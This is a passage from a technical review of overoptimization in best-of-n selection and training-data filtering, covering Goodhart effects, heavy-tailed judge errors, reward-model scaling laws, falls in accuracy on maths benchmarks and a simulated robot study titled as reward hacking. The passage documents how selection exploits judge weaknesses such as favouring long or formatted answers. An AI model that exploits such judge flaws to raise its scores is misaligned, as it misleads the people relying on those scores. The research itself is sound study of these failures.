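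Gui and colleagues extend the analysis to best-of-n with a quality scale that has a top and a bottom. As n grows, quality approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, quality levels off above the pool average. If the tails are heavier, quality eventually returns to the average, though this may take a very large n. They simulated errors from Student-t distributions with lighter and heavier tails. With the heaviest tails, quality began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation between score and quality they tried. With the lightest, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation made the decline smaller but did not prevent it.

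*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for sub-Weibull score distributions, a broad class that includes some heavy-tailed ones. For these distributions, the judge score can grow no faster than a power of log n. This rules out what happens in the reinforcement learning case that Kwa and colleagues studied, where a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying extremely close to the original by KL divergence. But a limit on the score does not guarantee quality, and for some sub-Weibull distributions Gui and colleagues show that quality returns to the pool average.

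Even light-tailed errors can make hard selection fail if their size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the judge scores items accurately unless their quality is between −1 and 1. These mediocre items get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. To score 8, an accurately scored item needs a quality of 8, which is far less likely than the error of at least 7 that a mediocre item needs. The highest scorers are therefore nearly all mediocre, and their average quality tends to zero as the cutoff rises.

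Gui and colleagues prove that if a judge's errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of quality, best-of-n converges on items of that level as n grows. If the judge is least consistent about bad items, heavy selection therefore ends up returning items worse than the pool average. In one of their simulations of this case, the quality of the selected items had fallen 1.9 standard deviations from its peak by n = 512.

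### What measurements of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The larger model's scores on the generated texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

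Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for the token sequences that the larger model would score highest. The best one they found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average score.

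This is evidence against heavy-tailed scores in those two models, but the theorems are about errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge a tension with Gao and colleagues, who saw quality fall under reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors depend on quality, and they think the assumption that the two are independent probably fails in practice.

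Later measurements support that explanation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* scored 10,000 answers per problem with six newer reward models. Its summary figures cover each reward model on three combinations of dataset and answering model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, but the scores of incorrect answers varied more in 16. The paper found both patterns together on 71 percent of individual problems.

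If both sets of scores are normal, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. Suppose correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average. If incorrect answers have a spread 25 percent wider, n* is about 3,000. If it is 50 percent wider, n* is about 7. A modest difference in spread therefore separates a problem that no developer would encounter from one that appears almost at once.

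The scores of incorrect answers may have a wider spread because some are very low, so a wider spread does not prove that incorrect answers dominate the top. On grade-school maths problems, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail below the average than above it for all six reward models. A formula that assumes a normal distribution would then exaggerate the danger.

Some papers use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), scores have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many replies score close to it. The tail estimates for 500 prompts ranged from light to heavy, which suggests that one value of n may suit some prompts much better than others. This result does not contradict Kwa and colleagues' finding of light tails, because the two groups measured different things.

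Checking true quality at the top of the ranking is more direct than inferring it from the shape of the tail. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers (Python programming, mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following), using 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of replies by score were correct at least as often as the average reply to the same prompt. The six exceptions were all on the Python programming benchmark. The top eighth contains only four replies per prompt, though, so the check would probably miss much rarer faults.

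All these measurements are of trained reward models. A prompted judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because no score can exceed 10. Ties at the maximum also limit how far selection can amplify a fault. If a quarter of the items that get a 10 are faulty, even the strictest selection returns a faulty item 25 percent of the time.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

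Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels across a whole dataset. In the worked example, the judge ranks 66.0 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with 66.7 percent if the faulty items are removed. Few validation sets are large enough to detect that difference, yet best-of-100 lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations with the faulty items and raises it by 1.25 without them.

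Average agreement can also be misleading when n is small, even without rare faults. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, which many developers would find acceptable. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Best-of-4 captured 21 percent of the gain over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, and it picked the best reply 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation and only approximate true quality.

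The two correlations differ because the judge can recognise which prompts get better replies without being able to rank the replies to any one prompt. Only 26 percent of the variance in judge scores and 19 percent of the variance in reference scores lies within prompts, so the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts get better replies, which doesn't help to choose between replies to the same prompt.

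Under the noise formula, best-of-n selection with a perfect judge raises quality by g(n) within-prompt standard deviations. Selection with a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with quality raises it by ρ·g(n), so it should achieve about a fraction ρ of the possible gain. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 prompts fits this prediction well.

| Judge | Correlation across all replies | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible best-of-4 gain |
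|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The rule failed in two of Landesberg's other tests, where correlations within prompts were 0.29 but the gain was only 2 percent of what was possible. One of these tests had just 24 prompts. The rule would also be unsafe at a large n, because four samples seldom include a rare fault. In the worked example, the correlation among ordinary items is 0.5 at every n.

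Ties explain part of the judge's weakness. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two replies to the same prompt equal scores 67 percent of the time. On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, having the judge compare replies directly removed most of the ties and raised the recovered share of the possible gain from 21 to 61 percent. When tied replies had different reference scores, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5 percent of the time, so the judge could often detect differences that did not show in its separate scores. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because the test included 500 easy pairs in which one reply was deliberately unhelpful.

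Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test of best-of-4, in which the judge compared every pair of replies to each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, selection achieved 26 percent of the possible gain using separate scores but only 12 percent using comparisons. With GPT-5, the share fell from 80 to 69 percent. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The tests are too small to be conclusive, with 100 prompts for one judge and 40 for the other, but they give developers a reason to test the exact selection rule they plan to use.

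The choice of test items can also hide a weak judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21 to 67 percent, but the judge was no better at choosing among the original four replies. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order also improved the overall correlation, by about 23 percent across the five judges, but left the gain from selection essentially unchanged.

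Ordinary accuracy is still useful if developers measure it within prompts. Gui and colleagues tested whether it could predict when limiting n would improve the results of their 13 reward models. It did about as well as their own measure of quality at the top of the ranking, scoring 0.97 against 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low accuracy is therefore a good warning sign, but high accuracy is weaker evidence of safety, because only 9 of their 130 tests showed a clear benefit from limiting n and none went beyond 32 replies. In one of their simulations, quality fell as n grew even though the judge had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

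## What happens to true quality as n grows

In theory, true quality can rise, level off or fall as n grows, depending on the judge's errors, and best-of-n experiments have found all three. The clearest falls involve trained reward models at large n. Researchers have tested prompted judges less, mostly at small n, and the results vary by task.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a wide range of instructions, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, took the place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold judge labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with each small judge and recorded the gold judge's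 scores for the answers it picked.

The gold scores first rose and then fell. One formula fitted the curves for all the judges:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the average gain in gold score over unselected answers, measured in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β differ from judge to judge.

If judge scores are normally distributed, the gain in judge score is about 1.3 times d for n between 10 and 60,000. If the judge's only errors were random noise, true quality would therefore rise almost in a straight line with d, with α at about 1.3 times the judge's correlation with true quality and β close to zero. A positive β means that true quality falls further below that line as d grows.

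Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Hard selection favors answers unlike those in the judge's training data, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, equals zero. This gives d = α/(2β), a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) and a gain of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

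| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Ten samples already give 83 percent of the best possible gain, and using almost seven times the best n lowers true quality by only 0.04 from the peak. The position of the peak is much more sensitive to β than its height is. If β were 10 percent larger, the best n would fall by half, from 147 to about 73, but a developer who stayed at 147 would lose less than 0.01 in true quality.

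Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. They found no satisfactory formula for the small judges' own scores, though these scores looked roughly proportional to d.

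Larger judges did better. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count, and β shrank as judges grew. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a judge of a given size.

More training data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

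Selection improved the answers of a 6-billion-parameter model less than those of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

The formula describes the results in the range tested, but it cannot hold for every n. It implies that quality falls without limit, while the worst best-of-n can do is always return the answer the judge scores highest. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the answering model, the small judges and the gold judge all came from the GPT-3 family, and an error that the gold judge shares with a small judge does not show up as a fall in quality. Quality as rated by people could therefore peak at a smaller n.

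### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If developers train a judge on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the best reachable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

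They prove this for a simplified model. There is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. This p has nothing to do with a keep fraction. It stands for the overlap between prompts, or how often a response the judge learned about on one prompt is also a candidate on another. The upper bound on the gain is

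σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the proof concerns K. Let R be the true quality of the chosen response. A standard inequality holds that, for any positive t, the average of t(R − μ) after selection is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(R−μ)) before selection. Before selection the choice of response has nothing to do with quality, so R is normal and that logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

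gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side equals σ√(2K).

The second half concerns M, the number of comparisons, which involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, a selection rule finds the top response among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), by the same kind of argument. This limit holds however the judge is trained, because the proof allows the selection rule to use the comparisons directly.

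Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The gain then grows as √min(K, log(p√(2M))). For large K and M, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

The paper concludes that K should be of order log(pM), because less selection wastes information in the data and more selection risks overoptimization. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, n should grow as a power of pM. But the rule is too loose to give an actual n, and nobody can read p directly from a real dataset. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at 7.6 nats and the lower bound at 3.8, which correspond to n of about 5,400 and 120. With p = 0.1, the corresponding values of n are about 550 and 11.

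In the theorem's model, extra selection beyond log(pM) stops helping, but an ideal judge, one whose scores equal the expected quality of each response given the data, never lowers true quality on average. When true quality does fall, the cause is how real judges generalise beyond their data, which the theory leaves out.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then evaluated each judge on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n up to 8,192.

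For the smallest judge, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M, so the returns to more data diminish fast. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M for this judge, at 95.4 percent against 95.1. For the two larger judges, √log M fit significantly better than log M when the labels were noise-free.

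The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is almost a straight line when plotted against log M. Each fit also uses just ten trained judges. The experiment therefore supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but supports the exact square root less strongly. Either way, more data adds little room for selection. Under the upper bound with p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only 38 percent.

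### Falls on problems with checkable answers

A gold judge is still a model and can make mistakes. Problems with known answers avoid this weakness because software can check whether the selected answer is right. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions from three benchmarks: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The OASST reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 512 answers to each question.

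| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of similar size, so the pattern was not specific to OASST. Accuracy fell by far the most on BIG-Bench Hard. With n = 512 answers to choose from per question, the judge almost always chose one that the checker marked wrong.

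Yu and colleagues examined the winning answers and found that the judge gave high scores to long answers with many visible steps, whether or not they were correct. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. One answer used numbered steps but halved David's total instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, so it gave a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. The judge scored it above 99.8 percent of the answers.

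That answer also failed to put the final number on its own line after a special marker, as instructed, and so did many other high-scoring answers. Yu and colleagues mention that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all present it in the required format, so part of the fall is probably due to sound reasoning in the wrong format. This is still a failure of the judge, since the prompt specified the format and the judge favoured answers without it. But a developer who cared only about the reasoning might find a smaller decline. A penalty for answers unlike those the model usually writes removed most of the fall on GSM8K.

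These falls seem to conflict with the results of Gui and colleagues, who rarely found the top-scoring answers less accurate than the average. The two studies used different judges and selected from different numbers of answers. A fault that affects one answer in 200 would appear in about 15 percent of Gui and colleagues' sets of 32 answers, but in 92 percent of sets of 512.

### Robot control with a faulty simulator

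Best-of-n can also be used to choose physical actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, November 2026). The model proposes n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator, acting as the judge, predicts the outcome of each one and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats up to 40 times per attempt. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, with 60 tasks, ten attempts at each and n up to 75.

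This design let the researchers choose exactly how the judge erred. In one condition, it misplaced objects by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In another, it underestimated how strongly the robot arm responded to commands, and in a third it overestimated this. The researchers measured true quality by whether the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

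| Judge | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator, n = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm responds too weakly, n = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly, n = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Objects misplaced, n = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |

On average, selection with a faulty judge was still slightly better than no selection. Across the three kinds of error, the share of safe completions rose from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. The errors removed much of the possible benefit, especially for safety.

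The falls appear in particular groups of tasks. When the judge assumed too strong a response, safe completions on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82 percent at n = 30 to 70 percent at n = 75, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. In a task of handing over a can of soda, completions fell from five attempts in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75.

Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results. This is a form of selection on a noisy score, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The fall on tasks near people, from 77 to 64 percent, persisted when they increased the number of attempts per task to 18. But the judge's score in that group also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so the result does not fit the definition of overoptimization, in which judge scores keep rising. A frying-pan task fits better, because the judge's average score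 rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between n = 5 and n = 75, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

The strongest evidence comes from individual decisions. The researchers took saved sets of 75 candidate movements and applied a stricter rule, discarding every candidate the judge predicted to be unsafe and then picking the one with the most progress. This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when given only the first five candidates in each set, and in 161 when given all 75. More candidates meant more chances of picking an unsafe movement that the judge had predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the judge's own predictions could catch these.

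Repeated selection makes such errors more serious than they would be in a chatbot. If each decision independently had a 1 percent chance of an unsafe choice, an attempt with 40 decisions would have a 33 percent chance of at least one.

### When a judge prefers the wrong answer

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical model of why some judges have a finite best n and others do not. In the model, a system makes n numerical guesses, and the judge gives the highest score to the guess closest to its own target. That target may differ from the true value, so the judge's error is a consistent preference for a wrong answer, with no random noise.

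Suppose the guesses are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of s, and the judge's target is off by a. Without selection the average squared error is s². As n grows, the selected guess gets ever closer to the judge's target, so the squared error approaches a². For large n, their general result simplifies to

error ≈ a² + C·(1/2 − a²/s²)/n²

where C is a positive constant. If a is less than about 0.71s, the second term is positive, and the error shrinks towards a² from above. If a is larger than that, the second term is negative. The error then approaches a² from below, which means that at some finite n it was lower than it will be at any very large n. If a is larger than s, selecting with a very large n is worse than not selecting at all.

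With a = 0.8s, for example, very hard selection cuts the squared error from s² to 0.64s², but some moderate n cuts it further. This happens because the judge's target lies to one side of the true value. With moderate n, the guess closest to the target usually falls a little short of it, on the side where the true value and most guesses lie.

The paper also analyses gentler selection, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. It finds that the best n can be finite when the judge's scores vary most on bad answers. Most measurements of reward models have found that scores do vary more among incorrect answers.

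### Do prompted judges behave the same way?

Halder and Pehlevan tested their predictions on GSM8K with two judges: Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that they prompted to score each solution from 0 to 10, and a process reward model, which is trained to check a solution step by step. With the process reward model, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose almost steadily with n, from 77 to 87 percent. With the prompted judge, accuracy rose by only about one point before declining at larger n.

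A more detailed prompt for the same judge left the best n about the same, but it did affect individual scores. For example, one solution reached the correct answer of 18 but stated along the way that 9 times 2 is 20. The judge gave it 0 out of 10 with a minimal prompt and 5 with a prompt that asked about the logic and the final answer.

These tests are suggestive at best. The paper describes them as qualitative, and its comparison of prompts used a single set of generated answers. On a benchmark of about 1,300 problems, a one-point gain is roughly 13 answers, so any later decline involves very few problems. The answering model also ran at a low sampling temperature, which makes its answers to the same question more alike and leaves less to choose between.

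The comparison does not show that prompted judges are worse as a class, either, since the process reward model was specially trained to check mathematics and the chat model was not. On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues saw a clear fall with a trained reward model. A judge's ability to recognise a correct solution to the problem at hand probably matters more than whether it is a reward model or a prompted one.

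Even with a very good judge, extra samples bring diminishing returns. In the mathematical model, error falls as 1/n² when the judge is perfect. In the GSM8K tests with the process reward model, Halder and Pehlevan measured exponents of only 0.187 for the Llama model and 0.063 for a small DeepSeek model, instead of 2. At those rates, ten times as many samples would remove about 35 percent of the errors for the Llama model and 14 percent for the DeepSeek model.

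*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) compares more judges on GSM8K answers written by several models. The language-model judges compared answers in pairs, and the reward models scored each answer separately.

| Model writing the answers | Random pick | Ordinary 8B chat model as judge | 70B language model trained to judge | 27B reward model | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 82.1% | 84.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
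| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 79.8% | 81.3% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 70B | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |

The ordinary chat model did better than a random pick, but on answers from Llama 8B it did worse than taking Llama 8B's most likely answer, which was right 85.7 percent of the time. The reward model did best in all three rows, though the 70-billion-parameter judge came close on answers from DeepSeek-Math. These figures measure how well each judge chooses from a given set of answers, so they don't show whether accuracy would fall with a larger set.

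There is also a clear case in which quality did not fall as n grew, even though the judge was a prompted model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied open-ended questions in medicine and science. The judge checked each answer against a rubric specific to the question, and the answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers separately. Best-of-4 improved the grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and best-of-40 improved it by 17.2.

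The second gain is 2.2 times the first. If the judge's only errors were random noise and quality were normally distributed, the gain would grow by a factor of 2.1, so up to n = 40 there is no sign of errors building up at the top of the ranking. The rubrics probably help a great deal, because a list of what a good answer to a particular question must contain is partly an answer key, which the judge in a typical chatbot setting doesn't have. But the grader also relies on rubrics, so if the selected answers got worse in some way that the rubric doesn't mention, neither model's scores would show it.

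Without an answer key, a prompted judge can accept many wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model write programs and then judge them without running them. Only 30 percent of the programs passed hidden tests, but the judge accepted about 58 percent of all the programs, including 44.5 percent of the incorrect ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be larger when the model writing the answers is weak. On difficult competition maths problems, where a larger Qwen model was right 64 percent of the time, the gap was only 9 percentage points.

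When the judge only accepts or rejects, errors like these make accuracy level off as n grows. Once n is large enough for almost every set to contain an accepted program, best-of-n picks one of the accepted programs at random. In Zhou's example, about 46 percent of accepted programs are correct. If all the problems were alike, accuracy would rise from 30 to about 46 percent and stay there, while the share of selected programs that the judge had accepted would approach 100 percent. Zhou found such a gap between acceptance and accuracy under best-of-16 on programming problems, and its size depended on how strict the judge's prompt was.

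A scale from 0 to 10 allows harder selection than a yes-or-no verdict, but ties at the top score limit selection in the same way. Whether true quality falls before it settles depends on whether the answers with the top score are worse than those scored just below them.

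## How strict a cutoff on training data should be

A cutoff on training data keeps thousands or even billions of items, and the model learns from all of them. If 5 percent of a 10,000-example training set confidently cites invented studies, the model trains on 500 examples of the same bad habit.

The value of a training set also depends on more than the average quality of its items. A model gains little from a hundredth clear explanation of photosynthesis, but it may learn a good deal from a mediocre page on a disease that no other page mentions. A stricter cutoff can therefore raise the average quality of the kept items and still produce a worse model. This could happen even with a perfect judge, so the curve Q(u) alone is not enough to choose a cutoff. In the experiments below, true quality means how well the trained model answers test questions or predicts text it has not seen.

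### Three causes of decline and how to separate them

One cause is judge error. As the cutoff rises, items that the judge overrates can make up a larger share of the data kept. Many web filters use a small classifier that predicts a large model's ratings of educational value, typically on a scale from 0 to 5. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the cutoff.

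A strict cutoff can also leave too little data. Keeping 2 percent of a billion tokens leaves 20 million, and training on more than that means repeating text.

Lost variety is harder to notice, because every kept item may be good. In the honesty example, the cutoff at 8 removed every reply to 40 of the 100 questions. Web filters often treat Wikipedia-like pages as the standard for good writing, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that such classifiers may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language. A judge error causes this loss, but a perfect judge could cause a similar one if the pages on some subject were slightly worse than the rest.

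The remedies differ. Judge error calls for a better judge, too little data for a larger pool or a milder cutoff, and lost variety perhaps for a separate cutoff within each topic. A developer who sees a decline needs to know which cause is at work, and each of these comparisons rules something out:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Several cutoffs, equal amounts kept | Amount of data | Judge error and lost variety |
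| Several cutoffs on one fixed pool | Raw data available | All three causes together |
| Selected items against an equal number of random ones | Amount of data | Net value of the judge's choices |
| Random samples of several sizes from the kept items | Judge and cutoff | Amount of data |
| One cutoff for the whole pool against one per topic | Judge and amount of data | Mostly lost variety |

The random subset is especially useful because it splits the result of a fixed-pool experiment into two parts:

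selected − full pool = (selected − random) + (random − full pool)

The first bracket measures the effect of the judge's choices at that size, and the second measures the loss from using less data. If the first bracket is negative, the developer would have done better to pick the same number of items at random.

### A rise and fall with the amount of data held constant

Leo Gao, who later led the work on reward models described above, tested the common belief that discarding more web text always leaves better training data in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). Gao filtered pages from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The judge was a simple classifier trained to tell these pages from those in OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

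Gao copied GPT-3's filtering rule, which makes the cutoff partly random. The rule keeps a document with score s, between 0 and 1, with probability (2 − s)^−α, so a larger α means a stricter filter. A document with a perfect score is always kept. One with a score of zero is kept half the time at Gao's mildest setting, α = 1, and once in 256 times at the strictest, α = 8. The six settings discarded between 41 and 93 percent of documents, so the maximum amplification ranged from 1.7 to about 15.

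Gao drew on more raw data when the filter was stricter, so every training set contained 40 gigabytes of text. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, all for the same number of steps, and tested them on 13 tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, and on almost every task a less heavily filtered model did best. The judge's scores must have kept rising throughout, so this is overoptimization in the strict sense. A shortage of data can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the training sets were all the same size.

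Gao's error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The position also differed between tasks. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7 percent of their data, which gives a maximum amplification of about 77, but they did not publish a detailed analysis of whether they had discarded too much.

Gao suspected that the classifier favoured pages like those in OpenWebText2 rather than good text in general. To test this, Gao trained two more classifiers, one to recognise book-like text and one to recognise text like medical abstracts, and applied them to the filtered data. If the filter were selecting for quality, the shares of both kinds of text should have grown as it removed more junk. Instead, the book-like share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents,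 then fell sharply. The medical share began to fall earlier.

Gao attributed the loss of accuracy to regressional Goodhart, but ordinary independent noise cannot reverse a gain, as Gao and colleagues showed in a derivation a year later. The classifier's bias against certain kinds of text is a better explanation. Suppose half a pool is junk, a tenth is books and medical writing, and the rest is web articles, and the classifier ranks them in that order from worst to best. Keeping 50 percent removes all the junk, while keeping 40 percent also removes every book and medical text. The score tracks quality in the lower half of the ranking but genre in the upper half, which is closer to extremal Goodhart.

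The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) gives a similar explanation, that the filtering target represented good text poorly. The evidence for this is still indirect. Book-like text began to disappear well before accuracy fell on LAMBADA, a test that uses passages from novels. Accuracy fell only after filtering had discarded about another 20 percentage points of the data, a gap Gao attributed to differences between the test and the book collection. Restoring the missing books and medical texts, or filtering each genre separately, would have tested the explanation more directly.

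### What later sweeps of the keep fraction found

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and Oxford repeated this kind of sweep with several reference sets in place of OpenWebText2. They trained classifiers to tell each reference set from a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, then trained 350-million-parameter models on the highest-scoring documents. The corpus was so large that no model had to train on the same text twice, even at the strictest cutoff.

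With four of the five reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved as the cutoff got stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped when the keep fraction became too small, probably because the selected text was too specialised. So a strict cutoff does not always reverse the gain.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested how well the same models predicted the text of the reference set itself, and got a different result. For every set except ARC-Easy's own questions, prediction improved and then worsened as the filter tightened, and the best fraction of data to keep was often large. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

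This happens because an ideal classifier of this type ranks each kind of text by its share of the reference set divided by its share of the web. Suppose one kind makes up 10 percent of the reference set and 5 percent of the web, and another makes up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict enough cutoff keeps only the second kind, although it is just 1 percent of the text the developer chose as good. When the researchers split one reference set into ten groups by score, tighter filters steadily improved prediction of the top group and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom one.

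This part of the reference set happened to resemble the science questions, so accuracy kept rising. Whether the cutoff was too strict therefore depends on what the developer wants. A developer who cares about school science would tighten it further, while one who wants a model of the whole reference set would relax it.

In another test, the researchers divided the web corpus into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on bands of average quality predicted the top 5 percent of documents better than a model trained on that top 5 percent. They suggest that the average bands may be more diverse, and recommend using quality filters mainly to remove bad data, not to extract a small "golden" subset.

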